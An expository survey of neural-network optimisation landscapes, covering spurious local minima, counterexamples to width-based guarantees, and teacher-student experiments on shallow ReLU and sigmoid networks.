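The kinks of a piecewise linear activation divide the parameter space into cells. For a shallow ReLU network, the equation wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ = 0 describes a boundary between parameters for which neuron j is active on example i and parameters for which it is not. Inside a cell, each neuron is active on a fixed set of examples, so the output on example i is

Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ), summed over the neurons active on it.

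Inside a cell, the network's output depends only on the products vⱼwⱼ and vⱼbⱼ and is linear in them, so under a convex loss the risk is convex in these products. He et al. and *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 1* use this convexity to prove that, for one hidden layer and one output, every local minimum inside a cell has the lowest risk in that cell. If some vⱼ is zero, the proof changes wⱼ, which leaves the risk unchanged. The proof for linear networks uses the same step. A linear activation has no kinks, so the whole parameter space is a single cell and every local minimum is global.

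When there are several cells, each can have its own lowest risk. In the three-point example, the boundaries b = w, b = 0 and b = −w divide the plane of one neuron's hidden weight and bias into six sectors, so two neurons have 36 cells. The count below comes from solving the least-squares problem in each cell and checking whether the solution lies inside it.

| Risk at the local minima inside the cell | Outputs at −1, 0 and 1 | Number of cells |
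|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 2/9 | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1 | 12 |
| 2/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| no local minimum inside | – | 18 |

This network therefore has bad minima besides the affine fit, some of them worse. In twelve cells, the neurons fit one outer example and are inactive on the other. In the cell with a risk of ⅔, both neurons are inactive everywhere, and the landscape is flat.

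He et al. also state that, for a strictly convex loss, a path of constant risk connects all the local minima in a cell, but this can fail. Suppose the labels are −1, 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons, with no output constant, are active on all three inputs. An output of zero at the middle input requires v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ = 0. Both biases are positive in this cell, so the output weights must have opposite signs to fit the labels. Either neuron can have the positive weight, but a path of constant risk between the two cases would have to pass through v₁ = v₂ = 0, where the network outputs zero everywhere and does not fit the labels.

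Bad minima may exist in some cells but still be rare. If the hidden weights and biases in the three-point example are drawn independently from the same Gaussian, each neuron has a ¼ chance of being active on all three inputs and a ¼ chance of being active on none. The chance that every neuron is one of these two types is ¼ for two neurons but about 0.001 for ten.

Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, count activation patterns, the tables of which neurons are active on which examples. They prove that if the width is at least n/d and at least of order log(n/(εd)), then for all but a fraction ε of the patterns and for almost every data set, every differentiable critical point with that pattern and nonzero output weights has zero risk.

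Their count includes patterns that no weights can produce. With 1,000 examples of 20 coordinates and no biases, each neuron has about 10³⁰¹ conceivable patterns, but only about 10⁴⁰ can occur, so the theorem gives little information about the cells that exist. It does cover those cells when d is at least n, and a separate theorem covers them for one-dimensional inputs at a width of order n log(n/ε). In *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 2*, Liu (2020) used linear programming to test for minima inside cells in experiments on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found no bad ones in almost all of weight space once some hidden neurons were active.

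### Spurious minima from the power to interpolate

Yun and He and their co-authors find better points by explicit construction, which becomes harder as the activation becomes more complicated. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, replace the construction with a short argument by contradiction. For a shallow network with squared error, it goes as follows. Suppose that the best affine fit is a global minimum, and let e be its list of errors, yᵢ − ȳ(xᵢ), which is not zero. One neuron on a straight piece of its activation is enough to reproduce the affine fit. A second neuron with output weight s then adds sφ(w, b) to the outputs, where φ(w, b) is the neuron's list of outputs on the training set. The risk changes by

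−(2s/n) φ(w, b)·e + (s²/n) ‖φ(w, b)‖².

If this is nonnegative for every s, then φ(w, b)·e = 0 for every w and b. But for a non-polynomial activation and distinct inputs, the lists φ(w, b) span the whole n-dimensional space, so e would have to be zero, a contradiction. The affine minimum is spurious because of the same spanning property that lets a network with n neurons fit any labels.

In the three-point example, e = (⅓, −⅔, ⅓), and the neuron ReLU(x) outputs (0, 0, 1). Adding a third of this neuron to the constant ⅔ lowers the risk from 2/9 to 5/27, or about 0.185.

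The general argument uses the universal approximation theorem, by which sums of enough non-polynomial neurons can approximate any continuous function. It works at any depth and for infinitely many inputs, so the result also holds for population risks on a bounded region. Christof and Kowalczyk assume a single output, at least two neurons in every hidden layer, and a continuous non-polynomial activation that is affine but not constant on some interval. The target must not be affine, a best affine fit must exist, and the derivative of the loss must be nonzero whenever the output differs from the target. With P parameters and input dimension d, the spurious minima then form a set of dimension at least P − d − 1. For the three-point data set and a network with two neurons and an output bias, this lower bound is 7 − 1 − 1 = 5.

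A second version of their theorem covers activations that are constant on some interval, as ReLU is for negative arguments. A single layer of such activations, of any width, is enough to create local minima with the same risk as the best constant fit. This version applies even to separable data under the logistic loss. For example, let the inputs be −1 and 1, with labels −1 and +1. A ReLU network whose neurons are all inactive outputs a constant, and the best constant, 0, gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, although the infimum is zero. The flat piece matters here. Yun and colleagues cite a result that, for the hinge loss on separable data, ReLU networks have bad local minima but leaky ReLU networks, which have no flat piece, do not.

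| Theorem | Activation | Hidden layers | Loss | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, first | two different slopes | one, with at least 2 neurons | squared | distinct inputs, no exact affine fit |
| Yun and colleagues, second | sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and others | one, with 2 neurons | squared | one set of three examples |
| He and colleagues | piecewise linear with a suitable kink | any number, each wider than the output layer | smooth, with zero derivative only at the label | distinct inputs, no exact affine fit |
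| Christof and Kowalczyk, sloping piece | continuous, not polynomial, straight on an interval | any number, each with at least 2 neurons | nonzero derivative away from the target, best affine fit exists | finite or infinite, no exact affine fit |
| Christof and Kowalczyk, flat piece | continuous, not polynomial, constant on an interval in one layer | any number and width | nonzero derivative away from the target, best constant exists | finite or infinite, target not constant |

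Christof and Kowalczyk also cite Christof's earlier work on squared error with finite data. It shows that these minima can lie arbitrarily far above the global minimum, and that penalising large weights does not remove them in general.

Not every nonlinear model has spurious minima. All the constructions that start from an affine fit need a region of parameters where the network is affine on all the data. If the inputs are Gaussian and the neurons have no biases, no such region exists, because each neuron is inactive on half of the inputs. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that two ReLU neurons trained to match a two-neuron teacher have no spurious minima in the population risk, as long as neither student neuron has all-zero weights. But for a three-neuron teacher in the plane, *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* constructs a spurious minimum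 for students of every width from three up. Tree tensor networks are nonlinear and can compute functions that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves that every local minimum of smallest norm is global if the network can represent the target.

### Linear and nonlinear networks compared

Having a low global minimum and having no spurious minima are separate properties. Small changes to the three-point data set give examples with either property alone, both, or neither.

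| Network | Labels at −1, 0 and 1 | Risk at the global minimum | Is every local minimum global? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | yes |
| Linear | 1, 0, 1 | 2/9 | yes |
| Two ReLU neurons | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | no, some have risk 2/9 |
| Two ReLU neurons | 1, both 0 and 1, 1 | 1/8 | no, some have risk 3/16 |

In the last row, the input 0 occurs twice with conflicting labels. The best outputs are 1, ½ and 1, which two ReLU neurons can produce, while the best affine fit is the constant ¾.

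The risk at the global minimum depends on all the lists of outputs the network can produce. But only the lists it can reach by small changes from its current weights determine whether its local minima are global. A linear network can only produce outputs that lie on a straight line, so it may be unable to fit the labels, but some small change always lowers the risk unless the network is already at its global minimum. Two ReLU neurons can fit the labels 1, 0 and 1 exactly. But when both are active on all three inputs, small changes again give only outputs on a straight line. To fit the labels, at least one neuron has to become inactive on some input, and no small change near the local minimum does that.

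## Does making the network wider remove the bad local minima?

Widening a shallow network to n neurons or more does not remove its spurious local minima, even if the activation is smooth. But at that width, if the activation is non-polynomial and the inputs are distinct, a continuous path leads from any parameter setting to zero risk without the risk ever rising. The remaining spurious minima are therefore flat, and the risk stays constant along the first part of the path out of them.

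Theorists long believed that enough width removes the bad local minima. In 1995 Yu and Chen published a theorem about shallow sigmoid networks trained with squared error. As Ding and colleagues restate it, every local minimum is global if the network has at least n neurons and some coordinate has a different value for every input. A survey by Bianchini and Gori counted the theorem among the main results on neural network optimisation, and later researchers hoped to extend it to deep networks. In 2019 Ding and colleagues showed that the theorem is false.

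### Where the argument breaks down

Most of the argument is sound. At a local minimum, the derivatives of the risk with respect to the output weights v are zero, which means

Φᵀ(Φv − y) = 0,

where Φ is the feature matrix and Φv − y is the list of errors. If Φ has rank n, the only list of errors that satisfies this equation is zero, so the network fits every label. With the sigmoid and distinct inputs, Φ has rank n for almost all hidden weights. Spurious local minima can therefore exist only at the exceptional hidden weights, which fill zero volume. This alone does not make them negligible, since the global minima of such a network fill zero volume too.

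Golikov spells out the step meant to handle the exceptions. Arbitrarily close to any exceptional setting there is another where Φ has rank n. From there, gradient descent on the output weights alone reaches zero risk, so it ends far from the exceptional setting. Golikov concludes that the exceptional setting cannot be a local minimum. But the descent starts at a slightly higher risk than the exceptional setting has, and it may have to travel a long way before the risk drops below that level.

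A network with one neuron and one training example can have a bad local minimum. Let the activation be t², the input 1 and the label 1, with input weight w and output weight v, so that the risk is (1 − vw²)². At v = −1 and w = 0, the risk is 1. At every point less than 1 away, v is negative, so the output vw² is at most zero and the risk is at least 1. The point is therefore a local minimum, although v = w = 1 gives zero risk.

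The feature matrix here is the single number w², which has rank 1 unless w = 0. If we move to w = 0.1 and then raise v, the risk falls from 1.0201 at v = −1 to zero at v = 100. It drops below 1 only once v is positive, which is outside the neighbourhood.

Golikov's version of the theorem allows any nonzero analytic activation, so this example contradicts it. Ding and colleagues mention the same activation but call the example brittle, because replacing t² with t² + 0.01 removes the bad minimum. Refuting the claim for the sigmoid takes a different construction.

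### A counterexample at every width

Making the network wider does not always remove the bad local minima. A data set with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels 1, 0 and 1 is enough to show this. If each of m sigmoid neurons has a hidden weight of 0, a bias of ln 2 and an output weight of 1/m, then each neuron outputs ⅔ on every input, and so does the network. This is a local minimum with a risk of 2/9, however large m is.

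The concavity argument for the two-neuron version of this setting works for any m. If each hidden weight and bias changes by less than 0.34 and each output weight by less than 1/m, all the output weights stay positive and all the sigmoids stay on their concave part. The setting is therefore a local minimum at every width, even though any network with at least three neurons can fit the labels exactly. Yu and Chen left out biases, but a constant input coordinate supplies them, and the other coordinate still separates the inputs.

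At this minimum every entry of Φ is ⅔, so Φ has rank 1. The neurons all produce the same output, and adding more of them does not help until their outputs differ.

The general theorem of Ding and colleagues covers networks of any depth and width whose last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation must be twice differentiable near some point where its value, slope and second derivative are all nonzero. Sigmoid, softplus, ELU and Swish (t times the sigmoid of t) all qualify.

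To see where the other conditions come from, take a shallow network with zero hidden weights and all biases equal to a. After small changes δw and δb, a neuron's output is approximately

σ(a) + σ′(a)(δb + δw·x) + ½σ″(a)(δb + δw·x)².

On the training set, this is a combination of the constant list, the d lists of input coordinates, and the d(d + 1)/2 lists of products of two coordinates. Ding and colleagues choose labels that make the list of errors perpendicular to all of these except the squares of single coordinates. The squares can enter the combination with only one sign, and with that sign they move the outputs away from the labels.

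Suitable labels exist if all the lists are linearly independent. This requires the number of examples, n, to be greater than d²/2 + 3d/2, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. Above that threshold, the lists are independent for almost all inputs. For 20 coordinates, 231 examples are enough. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image, so it would need more than 4.7 million training images, but it has only 50,000. The theorem therefore does not apply to CIFAR-10, though its landscape may still have bad minima.

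The construction also works only for special labels. On the three-point data set, it requires the two outer labels to be equal, so it does not cover (1, 0, 1.1). For 1,000 examples with 20 coordinates and one output, the suitable labels form a set of at most 790 dimensions in the 1,000-dimensional space of possible labels, so labels with random noise would almost never be among them. The construction still refutes the 1995 claim, which allowed any labels.

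A separate theorem removes this restriction for shallow sigmoid networks with one-dimensional inputs, more than five examples and at least n neurons. (The paper's introduction puts the threshold at five.) For almost all inputs, the labels that produce a spurious minimum have positive measure, so labels drawn from a Gaussian have a positive chance of producing one, though the theorem does not quantify this chance.

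Its proof starts from specially chosen labels and merges all the neurons at the spurious minimum into one, which gives a strict local minimum of a one-neuron network. Small changes to the labels shift a strict minimum slightly but don't remove it, and splitting the neuron again gives a local minimum of the wide network for the new labels. Ding and colleagues leave open whether some other combination of conditions, such as a five-layer sigmoid network with randomly perturbed labels, excludes bad minima.

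They originally conjectured the opposite of what they proved. For one training example and one neuron, they found that a continuous activation produces no bad minima as long as it has no local minimum or maximum with value zero. The activation t² fails this condition because its minimum value is zero. For two examples with distinct one-dimensional inputs and at least two neurons, there are no bad minima if the activation is analytic, is nonzero at 0 and has a slope that is never zero. The sigmoid meets these conditions. The proof failed for three examples, which led them to the counterexample.

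The construction needs at least three examples. With two distinct scalar inputs, the constant vector (1, 1) and the input vector (x₁, x₂) span the plane, so an error vector orthogonal to both must be zero. With three examples, a nonzero error vector can be orthogonal to both the constant vector and the input vector, and changing the height or slope of the fitted line then cannot reduce the error.

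### Ledges, basins and valleys

A hillside descends from left to right. The ground falls to a height of 1 at position −3, stays level until −1, and then falls to 0. Every point between −3 and −1 is a local minimum, since no nearby point is lower. But a walker can cross the ledge to the right and continue downhill without climbing. If the ground rose even slightly at −1 before falling, the ledge would be the floor of a basin, and the walker would have to climb to leave it.

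Li, Ding and Sun (2020) prove in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* that if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, every basin contains a global minimum. They define a basin as a closed and bounded set of settings, each with a lower risk than any nearby setting outside the set. The result holds for any continuous activation, any convex loss and any depth, provided that at least one coordinate has a different value for every input.

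Li and colleagues begin their proof with analytic activations whose value and first n derivatives at zero are all nonzero. With these activations, the feature matrix has rank n at almost all weights. After an arbitrarily small change to any setting of the weights, we can therefore follow a path along which the risk strictly decreases towards its infimum. A bad basin would have a rim of some positive height above its floor. If we start at the floor and the small change raises the risk by less than that height, the path begins below the rim. It would have to cross the rim to reach the infimum, which is impossible because the risk only decreases along it, so there is no bad basin. Li and colleagues then approximate an arbitrary continuous activation by activations of this kind, and show that a limit of landscapes without bad basins has none either.

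For ReLU networks, however, this theorem rules out nothing. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can move the network's parameters along a curve to infinity without changing the risk. No bounded set can contain all of such a curve, so ReLU networks of any width have no basins in this sense, good or bad.

The absence of spurious valleys can be guaranteed for ReLU networks too. The parameter settings whose risk is at most a given level may form several disconnected pieces, and a piece that contains no global minimum is a spurious valley. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Neural networks with finite intrinsic dimension have no spurious valleys*, prove that shallow networks have no spurious valleys once the width reaches the dimension of the space spanned by the functions that single neurons can compute. On n training inputs, this dimension is at most n.

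With squared error, distinct inputs and a non-polynomial activation, the risk can be brought to zero without ever rising if Φ has at least n columns. If the rank of Φ is below n, some nontrivial combination of its columns is zero. Adding a multiple of that combination's coefficients to the output weights doesn't change the network's predictions, so we can bring the output weight of one neuron in the combination to zero. That neuron's input weights can then change without affecting the risk. Since the columns it can produce span n-dimensional space, some choice of input weights raises the rank of Φ. Repeating this brings the rank to n, and moving the output weights in a straight line to an exact fit then lowers the risk to zero.

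A network of three ReLU neurons on the three-point data set illustrates the whole path. The path starts at the spurious minimum based on the best affine fit, where the network's outputs are ⅔ and its risk is 2/9. The table lists each neuron as (hidden weight, bias, output weight).

| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious minimum | (0, 5/3, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) | 2/9 |
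| Neuron 3 moves | (0, 5/3, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | 2/9 |
| Output weights shift | (0, 5/3, 2/5) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2/9 |
| Neuron 2 moves | (0, 5/3, 2/5) | (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2/9 |
| Descent | (0, 5/3, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |

The risk is constant until the last step. The ledge ends halfway through the first move, when neuron 3 becomes inactive at the input −1. From then on, a slight increase in neuron 3's output weight lowers the risk, which no small change could do before. Gradient descent would not follow this path from the starting point, because the gradient there is zero.

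The sigmoid counterexample also lies on a ledge. Shifting output weight between its neurons does not change the risk, and the ledge ends where one of the output weights reaches zero.

Researchers do not always distinguish a landscape without valleys from one without bad minima. Golikov cites a 2019 paper by Nguyen for the claim that all local minima of sufficiently wide nonlinear networks are global, while Ding and colleagues say the same paper rules out only valleys or basins.

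Networks with fewer than n neurons can have bad basins. For any n distinct one-dimensional inputs, Li and colleagues construct labels and an activation for which a network of n − 1 neurons has a strict local minimum that is not global. They choose the activation to suit the inputs, so the theorem does not show that such basins are common in narrow networks. They also give an example with a standard activation, in which a single Swish neuron computes v·swish(wx). The inputs are 0.1, 2 and 3, with labels of about −99.95, −1.18 and 6.51. There is a strict local minimum at v = w = 1 with a mean squared error of about 3,341, but the error falls to about 15 at v = 359 and w = −12.8.

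A width of n is large, but some image classifiers have layers that wide. Li and colleagues note that the widest layers of VGG and Inception have about 3 million and 1.3 million neurons, compared with 1.2 million training images in the ImageNet competition. An extension of their theorem allows the wide layer to come earlier in the network, as long as no later layer is wider than the one before it and the later layers have monotone activations. However, the theorem is about fully connected networks, and VGG and Inception are convolutional.

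With infinitely many inputs, no finite width is enough in general to remove the bad local minima. Ding and colleagues list a counterexample by Venturi and co-authors for the population risk. It works at any width but uses a specially chosen data distribution.

### When copying a neuron keeps a local minimum

Fukumizu and Amari showed in 2000 how the critical points of a narrow network reappear in wider ones. One way to widen a network is to replace a neuron with several copies that have the same hidden weights, and divide its output weight v among them in shares λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to 1. The wider network computes the same function, and if the original setting was a critical point, the new one is too. Shares can be negative or greater than 1, so each critical point of the narrow network becomes an unbounded flat set of critical points in the wide one.

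Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call this set a stationary plateau and work out which of its points are local minima. They assume squared error and an activation with a continuous second derivative. The answer depends on the shares and on a matrix that they call the inner Hessian of the copied neuron,

H = v Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

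A constant coordinate in xᵢ takes care of the bias.

The matrix appears when the copies move apart. Let copy j change its hidden weights by a small uⱼ, with Σⱼ λⱼuⱼ = 0 so that the first-order effects on the output cancel. Half the summed squared error then changes by approximately

½ Σⱼ λⱼ uⱼᵀHuⱼ.

If all the shares are positive and H has only positive eigenvalues, this is never negative, and moving the copies apart does not help. A negative share can reverse the sign. For a local minimum of the narrow network with nonzero risk, the plateau looks like this:

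| Eigenvalues of H | All shares positive | One share positive, the rest negative | Any other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | local minimum | saddle | saddle |
| All negative | saddle | local minimum | saddle |
| Some positive, some negative | saddle | saddle | saddle |

The sigmoid counterexample is a plateau of this kind. A single neuron with output weight 1 is copied m times, and the copies share that weight equally. The inner Hessian H is 4/81 in the direction of the hidden weight and zero in the direction of the bias. Because of the zero eigenvalue, the table does not fully settle this case. The concavity argument shows that positive shares give local minima. A lemma in the 2026 paper shows that the point is a saddle if any share is zero or negative, because H has a positive eigenvalue.

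If two copies have equal shares, with an output weight of ½ each, no small change lowers the risk from 2/9, or 0.2222. If the output weights are 3/2 and −½, the network still outputs ⅔ everywhere, but changing the hidden weights from zero to 0.3 and 0.9 lowers the risk to 0.2185. The second copy's hidden weight changes three times as much and its output weight is negative, so the weighted sum of the two concave curves bends upwards, as the labels do.

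This matters in practice when someone enlarges a trained network by duplicating neurons. Splitting the output weight equally between two copies, the obvious choice, preserves a bad local minimum if the inner Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. An uneven split with one negative share would turn the same minimum into a saddle. If the eigenvalues are all negative, the equal split, rather than the uneven one, creates a direction in which the loss decreases.

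Copying a neuron at a saddle point always gives saddle points, whatever the shares. At a local minimum, copying a neuron gives only local minima if small changes to its hidden weights leave its outputs on the training set unchanged. This is true of a neuron stuck on a constant piece of its activation, so duplicating it does not create a way out of the minimum. If the inner Hessian is not zero, the plateau always contains some saddles. The paper leaves open the narrow case of neurons whose outputs do change, but only in directions perpendicular to the errors.

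Widening the network therefore creates new ways to reduce the risk without removing the old local minima. If the inner Hessian of the copied neuron has only positive eigenvalues, a local minimum of the narrow network produces local minima at every greater width. These minima lie on a plateau that also contains saddle points with exactly the same risk.

### Guarantees for part of the parameter space

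Other theorems show that local minima are global in some part of the parameter space, or after a change to the network. *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) extends the full-rank argument to deeper networks with strictly increasing analytic activations and a layer of at least n neurons. A critical point has zero risk if that layer's feature matrix has rank n and the weight matrices above it have full rank. The paper also shows that the feature matrix has rank n for almost all weights, as Golikov notes. But the condition has to hold at the critical point itself, and it does not hold at the sigmoid counterexample.

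The corresponding rank condition on the Jacobian requires far fewer neurons, because the Jacobian can have rank n once md ≥ n. Soudry and Carmon (2016) use this for leaky ReLU networks in *No bad local minima*. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, Soudry and Carmon's result is that every differentiable local minimum has zero risk for almost every data set if the network has one hidden layer and md ≥ n, but it requires a form of dropout noise.

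The noise multiplies each neuron's output on each example by a separate random factor. The outputs are then no longer an affine function of the inputs, even when every neuron is active on every example, so the spurious minima built from the best affine fit disappear. The theorem does not cover ordinary training without this noise, or minima at the kinks of the activation, where the risk is not differentiable.

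The results of Karhadkar and colleagues don't require noise, but they allow exceptions. The most complete result is for one-dimensional inputs, where a neuron with a bias is active on all the inputs to one side of a threshold. This allows 2n activation patterns per neuron. If we pick patterns at random, the Jacobian has rank n when the neurons together have enough different thresholds.

At a width of 2n ln(n/ε), this happens in all but a fraction ε of the cells. Where it happens, every local minimum is global, including those at kinks. For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the width is about 23,000. The theorem requires about 24,400 neurons with positive output weights and as many with negative ones to guarantee that most cells also contain a setting with zero risk.

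Counting cells treats large and small ones alike, so Karhadkar and colleagues also measure volume. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, the Jacobian has rank n with probability at least 1 − ε for almost every data set, provided that the width is at least

(8/γ²) ln(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1).

The number γ measures how well random neurons tell the inputs apart. It is ½ if the inputs are all perpendicular to one another, but at most 1/18 if two of them are only 10 degrees apart. In the second case, with 1,000 examples of 20 coordinates each and ε = 0.01, the formula gives at least 21,500 neurons, which is more than 20 per example.

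Their experiments suggest that much smaller networks are enough. They drew random weights and Gaussian inputs 100 times for each combination of n, d and m, and recorded how often the Jacobian had rank n. The width needed grew in proportion to n, and more slowly when d was larger, in line with n/d. When d grew in proportion to n, a constant width was enough.

These experiments test the cells where training starts. If the Jacobian has rank n in the starting cell and no output weight is zero, that cell contains no bad differentiable minima. But gradient descent can cross into other cells, and neither the theorem nor the experiments determine which ones it reaches.

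## How often does training get stuck when the target is itself a network?

How often training gets stuck depends on the target and on the width of the trained network. When the target is a network of 20 perpendicular ReLU neurons and the trained network has the same width, gradient descent gets stuck above zero risk in about 94% of runs. For targets of up to 18 neurons, adding two neurons to the trained network prevents almost all of these failures. But for some targets, including one with only three neurons, spurious minima exist however wide the trained network is.

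### Why a network makes a convenient target

When a teacher network supplies the labels, a student at least as wide always has some setting of its weights with zero risk, so any risk left after training is optimisation error.

The usual set-up has no biases and fixes every output weight at 1. The coordinates of the input x are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If the student's neurons have weights wᵢ and the teacher's have weights vⱼ, the risk is

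R = ½ E[(Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ ReLU(vⱼ·x))²],

where E is the average over all inputs. This is a population risk, so the results do not carry over directly to a fixed training set.

Expanding the square leaves averages of products of two neurons, and these have an exact formula:

E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = (‖w‖‖v‖/2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and v. For vectors of length one, this is ½ if they point the same way, 0.159 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. With a one-neuron teacher, a student neuron of length one therefore has a risk of 0, 0.34 or 0.5 in these three positions. A computer can evaluate the risk and its slopes without drawing any data.

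### Spurious minima found by computer

Researchers had hoped that this setting was free of spurious minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is not. They ran gradient descent until it settled at a point with positive risk. A computer then bounded three quantities there, with guaranteed precision: the length of the gradient (at most ε), the curvature in every direction (at least λ) and the third derivative (at most B). Moving a distance t from the point changes the risk by at least

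λt²/2 − εt − Bt³/6.

When ε is tiny, this is positive at some small distance from the point, so a sphere of higher risk surrounds the point and there must be a local minimum inside.

Their smallest example has six student neurons and six teacher neurons, whose weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length one. Five of the student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron, with an overlap (the inner product of the two weight vectors) of 0.99. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with an overlap of −0.60, while the other five lean towards that teacher neuron, with overlaps of 0.31. The risk is 0.025.

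Safran and Shamir proved that such minima exist when the student and teacher have equal widths of 6 to 20 neurons, and in some cases when the student has one extra neuron. The result extends to inputs with more coordinates. When the inputs have many coordinates, it also covers nearly all randomly drawn teachers, because random directions are then almost perpendicular. To see how often training reaches these minima, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of widths up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

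| Teacher neurons | Equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |

The risk at these minima is close to zero. With 20 neurons on each side, the runs that got stuck had an average risk of 0.033. A function that always outputs the average label has a risk of 3.41, so the stuck students explained about 99% of the variance in the labels.

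### What one more neuron changes

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain part of the improvement. They take a spurious minimum of a student no wider than the teacher and split one neuron w into αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1. If the lengths of the original student's neurons add up to no more than the number of teacher neurons, there is at least one neuron whose split turns the minimum into a saddle point for every such α.

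Safran and colleagues could not prove that all spurious minima meet the condition on the lengths. In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98, just under the limit of 6. They also ran gradient descent 500 times for each width from 6 to 100, with the trained and target networks equally wide. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its neurons gave a saddle.

Splitting a neuron at a global minimum gives another global minimum. Extra neurons can share a teacher neuron's weight vector in any nonnegative proportions, so the isolated global minima of the equal-width student become continuous sets. The risk is convex near every global minimum when the widths are equal, but with even one extra neuron it is not convex near any global minimum where all the student's neurons are nonzero.

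In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field prove that adding two neurons is enough to turn several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima into saddles. One is enough for the family in which all the neurons are alike up to relabelling.

None of this rules out spurious minima that exist only in the wider student. Safran and colleagues mentioned this possibility but thought such minima were less common and much less of an obstacle.

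### Counting the neurons that point the wrong way

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, find such minima. Their analysis replaces the weights with overlaps, which are inner products between neurons: Q between student neurons, R between student and teacher neurons, and T between teacher neurons. The neurons' weighted sums are Gaussian, and the overlaps are their variances and covariances, so the overlaps determine the risk completely. With 17 student neurons and a fixed teacher of 17 neurons, Q and R have 442 distinct entries in total, whether the inputs have 20 coordinates or 20,000.

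How fast the overlaps change under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) also depends only on the overlaps. Huang and colleagues could therefore follow training by integrating equations for Q and R. The same equations describe stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once, in the limit of many input coordinates and small steps.

The runs' final risks clustered around a few values, one for each number of student neurons pointing away from their teacher neuron. The six-neuron example has one such reversed neuron. The other neurons compensate by changing their directions and lengths until the gradient vanishes, which leaves nothing to turn the reversed neurons around.

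To calculate the levels, Huang and colleagues assume that all the reversed neurons have the same overlaps, up to relabelling, and that all the others do too. At equal widths, this reduces the problem to 11 equations. The predicted risks closely match the clusters.

For a teacher with 17 perpendicular neurons, the equations were integrated from 10,000 random starts at each of three student widths. The last row of the table gives the runs not counted in the other rows.

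| Reversed neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Other outcomes | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

One extra neuron eliminates the minima with a single reversed neuron, as the splitting result suggests. Minima with two or more survive, and runs ended with four reversed neurons slightly more often than before. According to Huang and colleagues, these minima are new arrangements in which the extra neuron is active, not 17-neuron minima with a silent neuron added. Some of the other runs ended at width-18 minima with five or six reversed neurons, and others had not settled.

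The percentages are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The paper also compares training methods on the same task, and there plain gradient descent reaches the global minimum in 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% of runs. The last figure is far below the paper's other result for 19 neurons, 99.63%. Safran and Shamir had no stuck runs with two extra neurons, which fits the higher figure better. The two papers disagree about one extra neuron, where a third set of runs by Huang and colleagues got stuck 36.88% of the time, against 20.9% for Safran and Shamir. At equal widths, the two papers' stuck rates are close, at 86.79% and 89.7%.

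When gradient descent also trained the output weights, instead of leaving them fixed at 1, the success rates changed little, to 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48%. Fixing the length of each student neuron matters more, because surplus neurons help only if they can shrink to zero or share a teacher neuron's weight. With lengths fixed, the two surplus neurons of a 19-neuron student could do neither, and the lowest risk in any run was about 0.355.

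### A teacher for which no width is enough

Safran and Shamir always saw gradient descent reach a global minimum when the teacher had five or fewer perpendicular neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues show that spurious minima can exist even with a small teacher when its neurons are not perpendicular. Their teacher has three neurons of length one in the plane, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. A three-neuron student has a strict spurious minimum close to the following setting.

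| Teacher neuron | Opposite direction | Nearest student neuron | Length of student neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 190.1° | 1.39 |
| 150° | 330° | 319.9° | 1.00 |
| 240° | 60° | 65.4° | 0.60 |

All three student neurons point roughly the wrong way. The risk is about 0.004, compared with 0.25 for a function that always outputs the average label.

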